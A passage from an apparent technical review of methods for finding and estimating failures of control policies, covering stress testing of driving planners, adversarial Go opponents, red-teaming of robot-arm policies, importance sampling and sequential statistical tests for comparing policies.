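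The researchers tried two changes to the search agent's reward, in separate experiments. The first pays a bonus for failures that differ from those already found. It divides the path of each run into segments and averages the distances between matching segments of two paths. With this bonus, the search found three types of failure:

| Type of failure | Original reward | With the bonus for difference |
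|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| A car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car comes too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

The second change counts a collision as a failure only if the car was to blame. The researchers used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of driving rules that define a safe distance and how a car should respond when the gap falls below it. A collision counts if the car responded improperly in more than a chosen fraction of time steps. In a simpler scenario with one pedestrian, the original search mostly found collisions in which the car had done nothing wrong. With the blame rule, every collision the search found included at least one improper response by the car. In one, sensor noise led the car to keep driving when the pedestrian stepped out in front of it.

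The blame rule depends partly on the judgment of whoever sets its parameters. For example, the researchers assumed that the car reacts instantly. Allowing it a reaction time would change which collisions count as its fault.

### A commercial truck planner

Researchers had mostly tried these searches on simple driving models, which fail often. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) reported tests on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. The planner is partly rule-based, but the search treats it as a black box, as it would a learned policy. Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, supported the work and co-wrote the paper.

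In the test scenario, another vehicle merges into the lane in front of the truck. The search adds an error to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position at every time step. The researchers modelled the error as normally distributed, with standard deviations that grow with the distance ahead ($x$) and to the side ($y$):

$$\sigma_x = 0.02\,x + 1, \qquad \sigma_y = 0.00625\,y + 0.2$$

For a vehicle 50 m ahead, the standard deviation along the road is 2 m. These figures represent the largest error a safety requirement might allow, not the measured error of a real sensor.

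The researchers compared random sampling with two searches. One was adaptive stress testing. The other, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a generative model to produce sequences of errors. It started with 500 random sequences, kept the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, trained the model on those, and repeated the process with new sequences from the model. After 1,000 training runs each, the two searches gave these results:

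| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.023 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | about 3% | −1,491 | $0.518 |

The search was designed to find errors that cause collisions, so the 94.6% is not the truck's failure rate. Estimating a failure rate from such results takes a separate statistical step.

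Adaptive stress testing found collisions with little computation but did not achieve its stated aim of finding the most likely ones. Its typical collision had a log-likelihood almost 1,400 lower than that of one from the diffusion model, which makes it astronomically less likely. Its collisions also resembled one another. To cause a crash, the errors had to shift the other vehicle's apparent position to the left, but the search agent first shifted it to the right, which did not help.

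The researchers classified four of the nine collisions from the diffusion model as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it could. They attributed the other five to the planner. This test may be too lenient. On average, the required braking exceeded the truck's limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so the truck might have avoided some of the four by slowing down earlier.

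### Adversarial opponents in Go

In some applications, the disturbances come from an opponent who is trying to make the policy fail. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly in Go. KataGo, a program that learned by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first published in November 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo.

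The researchers trained their adversary in repeated games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see the network's weights and could only make legal moves. The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game early, when KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

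A new adversary trained against the protected version found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unprotected program at 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how far it looks ahead. At that setting, KataGo plays well above the best human level. At ten million visits per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

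The adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo, so no single scale of playing strength can describe these results. KataGo's strength is an average over the positions that arise in ordinary games, and ordinary opponents almost never build the position that the adversary aims for. People had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, none had exploited this weakness.

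KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from such positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In the second, an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the third, the researchers trained a new Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. They then trained fresh adversaries against each defended program:

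| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a fresh adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attack positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against an adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against an adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. After nine rounds, the program beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, and the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But defending against known attacks did not protect the program from new ones. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring, and a human can easily learn to avoid all of these variations.

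Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the win rates are weak evidence about other policies. Average and worst-case strength can differ for other policies too, because a high average does not limit how badly a policy can do in a situation that contributes little to the average. This matters most where someone can search for such situations. For example, attackers may practise against a copy of a policy that defends a computer network, whereas the people in a warehouse aisle are not trying to make a robot fail.

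### Searching for many different failures in robot policies

Developers who want to repair a robot policy need a varied collection of failures, not repeats of the worst one. Quality-diversity search is designed to produce such a collection. It sorts candidate scenarios into cells according to some description and keeps the scenario in each cell that is most likely to make the policy fail.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) applied this to robot-arm policies. Its method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera and the lamp, and the colours of the table and reflections. If a change makes the instruction false, for example by moving a bowl away from the plate it should be next to, a repair step moves the objects back just far enough to make it true again.

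The method runs the policy four times in each scenario. It reduces the activity inside the policy's network at the first step to two numbers, which determine the scenario's cell. Two scenarios that look different to a person but produce the same initial activity therefore fall into the same cell. A scenario receives no credit if all four runs fail, because the task might be impossible there.

The researchers compared Q-DEG with random changes near the standard settings and with a search that maximised failures without regard to variety. Each method had 3,200 rollouts. They then tested the original policies again on a held-out fifth of the difficult scenarios that each method had found. These are the success rates:

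| Policy | Standard tasks | Scenarios from random changes | Scenarios from the failure-only search | Scenarios from Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% | 29.2% | 27.9% | 54.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 56.3% | 45.8% | 47.2% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 77.4% | 55.0% | 38.0% |

Q-DEG's scenarios were the most varied for all three policies, but they were the hardest only for π0.5. Random changes were enough to expose failures in π0-FAST, so they are worth trying before building anything more complicated. Failures were harder to find in π0.5, and Q-DEG found more of them than the other methods did. Training π0.5 on its own successful rollouts in these scenarios raised its success rate on the held-out scenarios from 38.0% to 81.8%, but lowered it by 2.8 points on the standard tasks.

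In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for small changes to an object's shape that cause a policy to fail. Their method moves some points on the surface of a digital object and holds others in place, and the surface between them bends smoothly. A vision-language model suggests which points to move. The algorithm tests a group of deformed objects in simulation, keeps those on which the policy does worst, and makes further random changes to them. Testers can limit how far the points move on average.

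The researchers tested policies that grasp household objects, insert plugs into sockets and open drawers, and the search found shapes that reduced performance in all three tasks. When they tested some of these shapes on a real arm, success fell from 90% with the original object to as little as 22.5% with a deformed one. After further training in simulation on a deformed shape, success on the real version recovered to as much as 90%.

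*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for unsafe behaviour instead of failed tasks. The method added an object, such as something fragile, where the robot arm was likely to pass or close its gripper. If the arm missed the object, the algorithm moved it towards the nearest relevant point of the arm's path and ran the policy again, up to ten times. Across six policies, the targeted unsafe act occurred in 64.9% to 95.5% of episodes. In some of these episodes, the robot still completed the task.

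### Objection: the failures are unrealistic or impossible to avoid

A search that can change enough of the world will always find a failure, just as an Overcooked partner can always block the serving counter. Developers may reasonably ignore a failure that would never happen or that no policy could prevent. There are three replies to this objection.

| Reply | Doubt it addresses | Main weakness |
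|---|---|---|
| Weight failures by likelihood | Would this ever happen? | The answer is only as good as the probability model |
| Require that some policy can succeed | Could any policy have done better? | Without a capable second policy, testers may discard the worst failures |
| Reproduce the failure physically | Is it only a fault of the simulator? | Tests are slow, and some are too dangerous |

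**Weighting by likelihood.** Even a careful probability model can overestimate or underestimate how likely a failure is. Some of the near collisions with ACAS X involved a pilot suddenly climbing or diving towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged these cases to be even rarer than their model suggested, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that real pilots receive. The model in the truck study could underestimate some failures. It treats errors at successive moments as independent, so it gives almost no probability to a steady shift to the left, which a misaligned sensor could produce continuously.

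Likelihood is also a poor guide when an opponent chooses the situation. The ring of stones was extremely rare in ordinary games of Go, but once the researchers had found it, one of them learned the strategy and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games without help from a computer.

The most direct answer to the objection that a failure was unavoidable is to require that some policy can succeed in the same situation, which is also the idea behind measuring regret. Lee and colleagues built this requirement into a differential version of their search, which runs two systems side by side and rewards failures that occur in only one of them. From 2,700 starting situations, the search found 10 in which only ACAS X allowed a near collision and 22 in which only the older system, TCAS, did. One system's success is good evidence that the danger was avoidable. It is not quite proof,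 because the pilots' random movements could differ once the two systems had given different instructions.

Q-DEG uses a test that takes less work, requiring the policy itself to succeed at least once in four rollouts. This removes impossible tasks, but also solvable ones that the policy fails all four times. When Zhao and colleagues drew scenarios at random from the whole permitted range, none passed this test for π0-FAST and about 179 passed for π0.5. At least some of the rejected scenarios were probably solvable, and those would show π0-FAST's most serious weaknesses. Running a second policy or a scripted controller on the rejected scenarios would recover many of the solvable ones.

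Zhang and colleagues checked that the task was feasible when they first placed the hazard. After that, they relied on the argument that moving one object leaves a safe solution available. That argument is plausible on an open table but less so in a crowded cupboard, where testers should repeat the check after every move.

**Reproducing the failure physically.** The deformed objects provide the clearest evidence that failures found in simulation can also occur physically, because the real arm failed on them too. Zhao and colleagues also used a real arm, but to test their retrained policies, not to reproduce the failures they had found. Warner and colleagues did not test whether their collisions would occur outside the simulator. Engineers could check this safely by feeding the same position errors to a real truck on an empty track, with a simulated vehicle ahead, and seeing whether the truck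 brakes. The search cannot find failures that the simulator is unable to produce, so physically testing the failures it does find will not reveal them.

To save effort, testers can run a second controller on every failure in simulation to see which were avoidable, rank those by likelihood and severity, and reproduce only the most important ones on hardware. If the policy will face opponents, testers should not discard a failure just because it is unlikely in normal use.

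### When a search finds nothing

A search may find no failures because the policy has none or because the search is poor. Lee and colleagues found no near collision in 82 of their two-aircraft situations, and they say that either none was possible or the search missed it.

The settings of a search can greatly affect how often it finds failures. When Warner and colleagues tuned adaptive stress testing against the same truck planner, it caused collisions in 96% of 300 training runs at learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.0003, but in only 3% at 0.00005 and 0.001. A team that tried only one of the poor settings might have concluded that the planner was very reliable.

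A similar problem arose in the Go experiments. During the nine rounds of training, three versions of KataGo seemed hard to beat because the adversaries trained against them did relatively badly, but the final adversary beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these versions were no more robust than the last version and that those adversaries had got stuck during training.

Testers can measure how well a search works by planting failures for it to find. For the warehouse robot, a colleague could secretly alter copies of the policy. One copy might ignore people on its left while carrying more than 15 kg, and another might brake late after two sharp turns. The testers then run the search on each copy with the same settings and number of rollouts as for the real policy. The known fault in ACAS X was an accidental test of this kind, since the researchers found it without knowing it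 was there.

The larger the share of planted failures that the search finds, the more an empty result lowers the chance of a real fault. Suppose the testers think there is a 50% chance that the robot has a serious fault. If the search finds 90% of such faults, an empty result reduces that chance to about 9% (0.05 / 0.55). If it finds only 20%, the chance falls to about 44% (0.40 / 0.90).

This calculation assumes that the real faults are about as hard to find as the planted ones. People tend to plant faults they can easily describe, and the ring of stones in Go suggests real faults can be much stranger. Testers should therefore include failures from earlier versions of the policy among the planted faults, add some that occur only when several conditions are met at once, and report which ones the search missed.

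## How many rollouts are enough, and how to estimate rare failures

A search can show that a failure is possible, but developers also need to know how often it will happen in use. They have to estimate this from rollouts, and the estimate can be far off if there are few rollouts or the failure is rare.

### Confidence intervals and the 3/n rule

Suppose the warehouse robot completes its delivery in 45 of 50 rollouts, with scenarios drawn at random from the conditions it will work in. Its measured success rate is 90%, but a slightly better or worse robot could have got the same result by luck. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with the result. The upper limit for the failure rate is the highest rate at which five or fewer failures in 50 rollouts would occur at least 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the lowest rate at which five or more failures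 would occur at least 2.5% of the time. Here the limits are 3.3% and 21.8%, so the true success rate could plausibly be between 78% and 97%.

If the robot succeeded in 90% of 3,000 rollouts instead, the interval would run from about 89% to 91%. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving the width takes four times as many rollouts.

A test without any failures also leaves uncertainty. A robot with failure rate $p$ gets through $n$ independent rollouts without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

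$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A robot with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of a clean record, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below $3/n$.

After 50 rollouts without a failure, the warehouse robot's failure rate could still be as high as 6%, or 30 failures a day at 500 deliveries a day. After 3,000 rollouts without a failure, the upper bound is 0.1%, or one failure every two days. If one of $n$ rollouts fails, the upper bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and if two fail, it rises to about $6.3/n$.

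To pass such a test reliably, a robot has to fail much less often than the bound allows. A robot that fails once in 3,000 deliveries has a failure rate one-third of the 0.1% target, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 rollouts without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 28,000 deliveries. Testers should therefore plan more rollouts than the minimum, so that a robot can pass with a few failures.

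Testers also have to fix the number of rollouts in advance. A tester who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 3,000 rollouts in a row without a failure, even from a robot that fails once in 1,000.

### Why ordinary sampling fails for rare events

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, tested a policy that walks a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, across uneven ground. A rollout counted as a failure if the robot fell, hit the ground hard with its body or thighs, got stuck or ran out of time. The policy's failure rate was about 0.00036, so ordinary sampling would produce one failure per roughly 2,800 rollouts on average. A test of 3,000 rollouts would have about a one-in-three chance of showing no failures.

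One failure is also far too few for a good estimate. When failures are rare, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is about the estimate divided by the square root of the number of failures observed. With four failures, the standard error is half the estimate. Reducing it to a tenth of the estimate takes about 100 failures, or 280,000 rollouts for this robot.

Cars need even more testing. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company for which one crash that is the car's fault outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would need at least that many test miles for each new version of the policy.

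### Importance sampling

Testers can save rollouts by running hard scenarios more often than they occur in reality, and then correcting for the difference. Let $p(x)$ be the real frequency of scenario $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the probability that the policy fails in it. The overall failure rate is the average of $f$ over real scenarios. Multiplying and dividing by another distribution $q$, called the proposal, leaves it unchanged:

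$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from $q$, with each failure weighted by $p(x)/q(x)$. Testers can therefore draw $n$ scenarios from $q$, record $C_i = 1$ if rollout $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, and calculate

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,C_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose 2% of real deliveries take place on a wet floor, where an improved version of the warehouse robot fails 3% of the time. The testers run half of their 2,000 rollouts on a wet floor:

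| Floor | Share of real deliveries | Share of test rollouts | Weight | Rollouts | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 2% | 50% | 0.04 | 1,000 | 30 |
| Not wet | 98% | 50% | 1.96 | 1,000 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is 30 × 0.04 / 2,000, or 0.06%. In 2,000 ordinary rollouts, the testers would have expected only 1.2 failures, too few to estimate the rate reliably.

The same correction turns the output of an automated search for failures into a failure rate, if the search records how likely each scenario was under the proposal distribution and in reality.

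### When the proposal misses a type of failure

Now suppose the robot also fails in one of every 5,000 deliveries on dry floors, because sunlight reflects off a shelf. This raises the true failure rate to 0.08%. The 1,000 rollouts on dry floors have an 82% chance of including no such failure, which would leave the estimate at 0.06%. If one does occur, its weight of 1.96 adds almost 0.1 percentage points, and the estimate jumps to 0.16%. The estimator is still correct on average, but a single estimate is usually too low and occasionally much too high.

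The estimated standard error doesn't account for kinds of failure missing from the sample. With 30 wet-floor failures and no sunlight failures, it is about 0.01 percentage points, which makes the 0.06% estimate look precise. If the testers had run every rollout on a wet floor, the estimate would never include the sunlight failures, however many rollouts they added. The proposal distribution must therefore give some probability to every scenario in which the policy can fail.

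### Learning where a policy fails from its weaker versions

A good proposal favours scenarios in which the policy is likely to fail, but testers don't know those in advance. They could train a model to predict failures, but for a reliable policy it would take a huge number of rollouts to collect enough examples. Uesato and colleagues solved this by learning from earlier versions of the same policy, which failed much more often during training. Their method has four steps:

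1. During training, record the starting conditions of each rollout, the stage of training and whether the rollout failed.
2. Train a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training.
3. Draw starting conditions at their real frequency, but keep each one only with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability.
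4. Run the finished policy from the starting conditions that remain, and weight each failure to correct for the selection.

The square root comes from minimising the variance of the estimate. Chance events during a rollout affect the outcome, so a start with a 1% risk of failure should still get some rollouts. If the starting conditions completely determined the outcome, testers would ideally run only the starts that lead to failure. Under the square-root rule, a start with a 100% risk gets 10 times as many rollouts as an equally common one with a 1% risk, whereas sampling in proportion to risk would give it 100 times as many.

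The researchers tested the method on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and on the humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 rollouts. They compared it with ordinary random testing for finding one failure and for estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| Task | Random rollouts | Rollouts with the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a failure, car | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
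| Find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Estimate the rate, car | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five policies. Computing time for the humanoid fell about 61-fold, counting the 70 minutes spent training the predictor.

Estimating a failure rate benefits less than finding a failure, because the sample has to represent every important way of failing. The researchers could check that it did because they also measured the true rates with 5 million ordinary rollouts for the car and 20 million for the humanoid, which is more than most developers could run.

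The method also helped the researchers choose between policies. They compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved during training. After 500,000 random rollouts, 36 of the versions had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. With the predictor, they selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

The main assumption is that weaker versions of the policy fail in ways similar to the finished one. If late training removes the old failures and introduces a new one, the predictor may rate the scenarios that cause it as safe. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random testing and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This takes at most twice as many rollouts as random testing alone, but it does not help if both methods miss the failure.

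The savings also exclude the effort of collecting the training data, which the researchers already had. Training a policy purely by imitation produces no record of its own failures, so its developers would have to collect one.

### Importance sampling in 2026

He and colleagues collected such records by running the current policy and trained a small model to predict its failures. For the walking robot, the model scores 10,000 possible bumps and hollows at each step, and the simulator is more likely to pick those with high scores. The weight of a rollout is the product of its steps' weights.

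The researchers ran about 120,000 weighted rollouts each for the original policy and an improved system, and estimated failure rates of 0.0358% and 0.0147% respectively. In 681 pairs of matching rollouts, the original policy failed and the improved system succeeded. Ordinary sampling would have produced only about 43 failures of the original policy in the same number of rollouts, so the proposal distribution made failures at least 16 times as common.

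The result depends heavily on one risk model, which He and colleagues used to choose the training scenarios, to decide when the improved system should switch to a specialist policy, and to choose the test scenarios. If the model misses a type of failure, training is unlikely to fix it and the test is unlikely to sample it. The proposal keeps a 1% share of uniform sampling, so every bump has a nonzero probability. But a bump that the model rates as safe can have a weight of almost 100 for a single step, so one unexpected failure could dominate the estimate.

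The team also tested a real robot arm that put a banana on a plate, using 50 weighted trials. The estimated failure rate was 11.2% for the original policy and 3.7% for the improved system, with 95% intervals of 6.2% to 16.7% and 1.3% to 6.6%. The weights were very uneven. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which equals the number of trials if all weights are equal. Here it was 12.4, a warning that a few trials had a large influence on the result. The researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the 50 trials, so the intervals can't reflect a kind of failure that none of those trials contained.

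Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, limit the weights much more strictly. They draw a share $\alpha$ of the test scenarios from a region where a learned model predicts failures, and the rest at their real frequency, so no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.15$ the maximum is 1.18, so a failure outside that region counts only slightly more than it would in an ordinary test. The drawback is that 85% of the rollouts are ordinary ones.

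This cap yields an upper bound on the failure rate that holds for a finite number of rollouts. In a simulation of a car braking behind another, with a true failure rate of about 0.85%, the weighted bound approached the true rate faster than the usual binomial bound. The gain was small for a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million rollouts, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the binomial bound 1.43%, while the true rate was about 1.37%. The learned region missed some of the drone's failures.

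Neither failure was nearly as rare as the walking robot's, so these tests don't show how much the method would save for that robot. If no rollout fails, the weighted bound is worse than the ordinary one. At 95% confidence, it is about $8.6/n$ times the maximum weight, compared with $3/n$ for the ordinary bound. Testers who expect no failures are therefore better off with ordinary sampling.

### Comparing two policies without stopping too early

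When developers compare two policies by checking the results from time to time and stopping once one is clearly ahead, they get too many false positives, meaning conclusions that one policy is better when it isn't.

Suppose two policies are equally good, and a tester compares them after every 10 trials, up to 100, using a standard statistical test with a 5% chance of a false positive each time. The chance of at least one false positive across the ten checks is about 19%, because each check is another chance for random variation to make one policy look better. Adding trials because a first result was inconclusive, and then testing again, also raises the false positive rate.

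In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) found that a standard test exceeded its permitted error rate in simulated comparisons when they applied it after each trial. They propose a sequential test called STEP, which accounts for the repeated checks in advance. The tester chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 5%, and a maximum number of trials per policy.

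Before the first trial, a program then works out which results will allow the tester to stop. It spreads the allowed 5% chance of a false positive evenly over the possible stopping points, so with a maximum of 50 trials, the limit rises by 0.1 percentage points after each trial. At each point, the program marks as many combinations of the two success counts as it can as grounds for stopping, while keeping the total chance of a false positive so far within the current limit. Since the policies' true success rates are unknown, it checks this for a range of rates, with both policies having the same rate. During the trials, the tester only has to look up the current counts.

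| Comparison | Success rates | Maximum trials per policy | Trials until STEP decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, less and more training | 56%, 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28%, 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Carrot on a plate, more and less frequent distractors | 59%, 68% | 100 | Undecided |
| Carrot on a plate, two different policies | 68%, 76% | 100 | Undecided |
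| Spoon on a towel, simulated | 8%, 39% | 500 | 36 |
| Eggplant in a basket, simulated | 40%, 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes, simulated | 0%, 3% | 500 | 225 |

The first four comparisons used real robots. In the second and third, the researchers compared one policy under two sets of conditions.

Setting a high maximum adds few trials. When the researchers raised the maximum for the towel task from 50 to 500, STEP needed 23 trials instead of 19. Across the three simulated tasks, it needed 392 trials per policy, up to 32% fewer than the 554 and 578 that two earlier sequential tests needed.

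In the undecided comparisons, 100 trials per policy were not enough to establish differences of 8 or 9 percentage points. Differences of that size would look like clear progress in many robotics papers, which typically report 10 to 60 trials. Snyder and colleagues calculated that if the measured rates were the true ones, the tester would need to allow up to 500 trials to be confident of a decision. An undecided result doesn't show that two policies are equally good.

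### Using graded scores

A robot that completes five of six steps and a robot that never moves both count as failures. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, therefore developed a sequential test called N-SCORE for graded scores between 0 and 1. It keeps a running measure of the evidence, $X$, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the tester updates it using the scores of the new and old policies:

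$$X_{n+1} = X_n\,\bigl[1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\bigr]$$

The number $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly one result changes the evidence. The method uses the results so far to adjust $\xi$ before the next pair of trials. The tester declares the new policy better when $X$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a false-positive rate of 5%.

With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, for example, $X$ grows by half when only the new policy succeeds (a win) and halves when only the old one does (a loss). Eight straight wins take $X$ past 20, and with one loss it takes ten wins. If the policies are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely and $X$ does not grow on average. By a theorem of probability, the chance that $X$ ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, no matter how often the tester checks.

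The researchers applied the test to existing results for a pretrained policy and a policy trained on a single task. These totals include both policies' trials on five simulated tasks and five real-robot tasks. If the test reached no decision on a task, the task counts at its maximum number of trials.

| Method | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
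| N-SCORE, success or failure | 1,488 | 388 |
| N-SCORE, graded scores | 598 | 286 |

In simulation, evaluations with graded scores needed 70% fewer trials than a fixed-size evaluation and 53% fewer than STEP. Most of this reduction came from the graded scores rather than the new test. STEP still did better than the new test when trials were scored simply as success or failure, and an older sequential method needed only 260 real trials with the same graded scores.

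Graded scores also measure something different from success rates. On a task where a robot cuts an apple, N-SCORE used graded scores to reach a decision after 29 trials per policy, while STEP could not separate the success rates after 50. The scores gave equal credit for each step, so a policy that reliably completes the early steps could win even if it rarely finishes the task. Developers who care about task completion should check that the success rate favors the same policy.

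### Ranking many policies

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of policies. Ten policies form 45 pairs, so at least one mistake is likely even if each comparison has only a 5% chance of error. The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among the pairs. In the example above, the evidence for each pair would then have to reach 900 instead of 20, which takes 17 wins in a row instead of eight.

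*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) starts with such a division of the error allowance among pairs of policies, but reuses the shares. When the test settles one pair, the method transfers that pair's share to the pairs that are still open, so they need less evidence. It also chooses which policy to run next, favouring policies in comparisons with a large allowance. If the tests show that policy A beats B and B beats C, the method doesn't need to compare A with C separately.

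Testers can stop at any time and report a partial ranking, and the chance that it contains any error stays below the limit they chose. They can also use simulation results to set the initial allowances, as long as they do so before the real trials begin. A misleading simulation then wastes trials but does not make errors more likely. The method needed up to 50% fewer real trials than existing methods with similar guarantees.

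### Rollouts that are not independent

The $3/n$ rule and these sequential tests assume that rollouts are independent. Rollouts often share a layout, a task or a starting state, and then their results tend to agree. If testers run $m$ rollouts in each layout, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same layout, $n$ rollouts are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

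independent ones. Suppose the warehouse testers run 60 rollouts in each of 50 layouts, 3,000 in all. With a correlation of just 0.1, these are worth about 435 independent rollouts.

The effect can be even greater if none of the 3,000 rollouts fails. The testers can then be confident that the average failure rate in those 50 layouts is below 0.1%. But they have sampled only 50 layouts, so the robot could still fail every time in up to 6% of other layouts.

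The towel comparison has a similar limit. Each policy had ten trials from each of five starting arrangements, so the result is stronger evidence about those arrangements than about towels in general.

Jobs also affect one another if nobody resets the scene between them. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes simulated factory tasks, such as loading containers onto a conveyor, in which one job's outcome changes the conditions for the next. It recommends treating each whole run as one observation, because counting jobs separately would understate the uncertainty. Small failure rates also add up over a run. If jobs were independent, a robot that succeeds in 95% of them would complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time, and one that succeeds in 99% would do so 82% of the time.

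Testers can calculate an interval from grouped rollouts by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random, with replacement, and measuring how much the result varies. He et al. did this for 2,000 LIBERO starting states, running each policy three times from each state. Their improved system reduced the failure rate by 0.47 percentage points. The 95% interval was 0.12 to 0.82 points when they resampled starting states within each task, and 0.07 to 0.98 when they resampled whole tasks. The wider interval is the relevant one for claims about new tasks. Such intervals are unreliable when there are only a handful of groups.

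Running two policies in the same scenarios can also help in comparing them, because differences in difficulty affect both and largely cancel out. The testers still have to resample the two policies' results from each scenario together.

### The worst few percent of outcomes

An average can hide a small number of very bad rollouts. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average of the worst outcomes only. To estimate the 5% CVaR from 200 rollouts, testers sort them from worst to best and average the worst ten. In general, if $L_{(1)} \ge L_{(2)} \ge \dots$ are the costs of $n$ rollouts in descending order, the estimate for the worst share $\beta$ is

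$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta n}\sum_{i=1}^{\beta n} L_{(i)}$$

when $\beta n$ is a whole number. These invented results are for delivery times of two warehouse robots:

| Robot | Average of the other 190 deliveries | Average of the worst 10 (5% CVaR) | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59 seconds | 79 seconds | 60 seconds |
| B | 50 seconds | 250 seconds | 60 seconds |

The robots have the same overall average, but robot B occasionally blocks the aisle for minutes. A company might still prefer B for its faster typical delivery if delays don't matter much, so testers should report both numbers.

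CVaR adds almost no information when rollouts are scored only as success or failure. If the failure rate is 1%, failures make up 20% of the worst 5% of rollouts, which only restates the failure rate. If the failure rate is above 5%, all of the worst 5% are failures, so CVaR is the same whether the rate is 6% or 60%. CVaR needs a graded measure of harm, such as contact force, delay or the value of damaged goods.

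CVaR estimates also depend on few rollouts. The 5% CVaR above uses ten of the 200 rollouts, and a 1% CVaR would use two. A collision that happens once in 10,000 deliveries would probably not appear in the 200. Importance sampling can help with CVaR too. Testers run more of the hard scenarios, take the worst outcomes until their weights add up to 5% of the number of rollouts, and compute the weighted average of those outcomes. As with failure rates, the result can still be far too low if the proposal rarely includes the scenarios that cause the greatest harm.

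## Whether the test setting predicts real performance

Most tests of control policies run in a substitute for the real world. A physics simulator uses objects' shapes, masses and friction to compute how they move. A learned world model is a neural network, usually a video generator, that predicts the next camera images from the policy's actions. A recorded log replays captured sensor data regardless of what the policy does.

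A confidence interval applies only to the setting that produced the data. If the warehouse robot completes 90% of 3,000 simulated deliveries, the interval from 89% to 91% describes its success rate in the simulator. Another 30,000 simulated deliveries would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the robot's success rate in a real warehouse.

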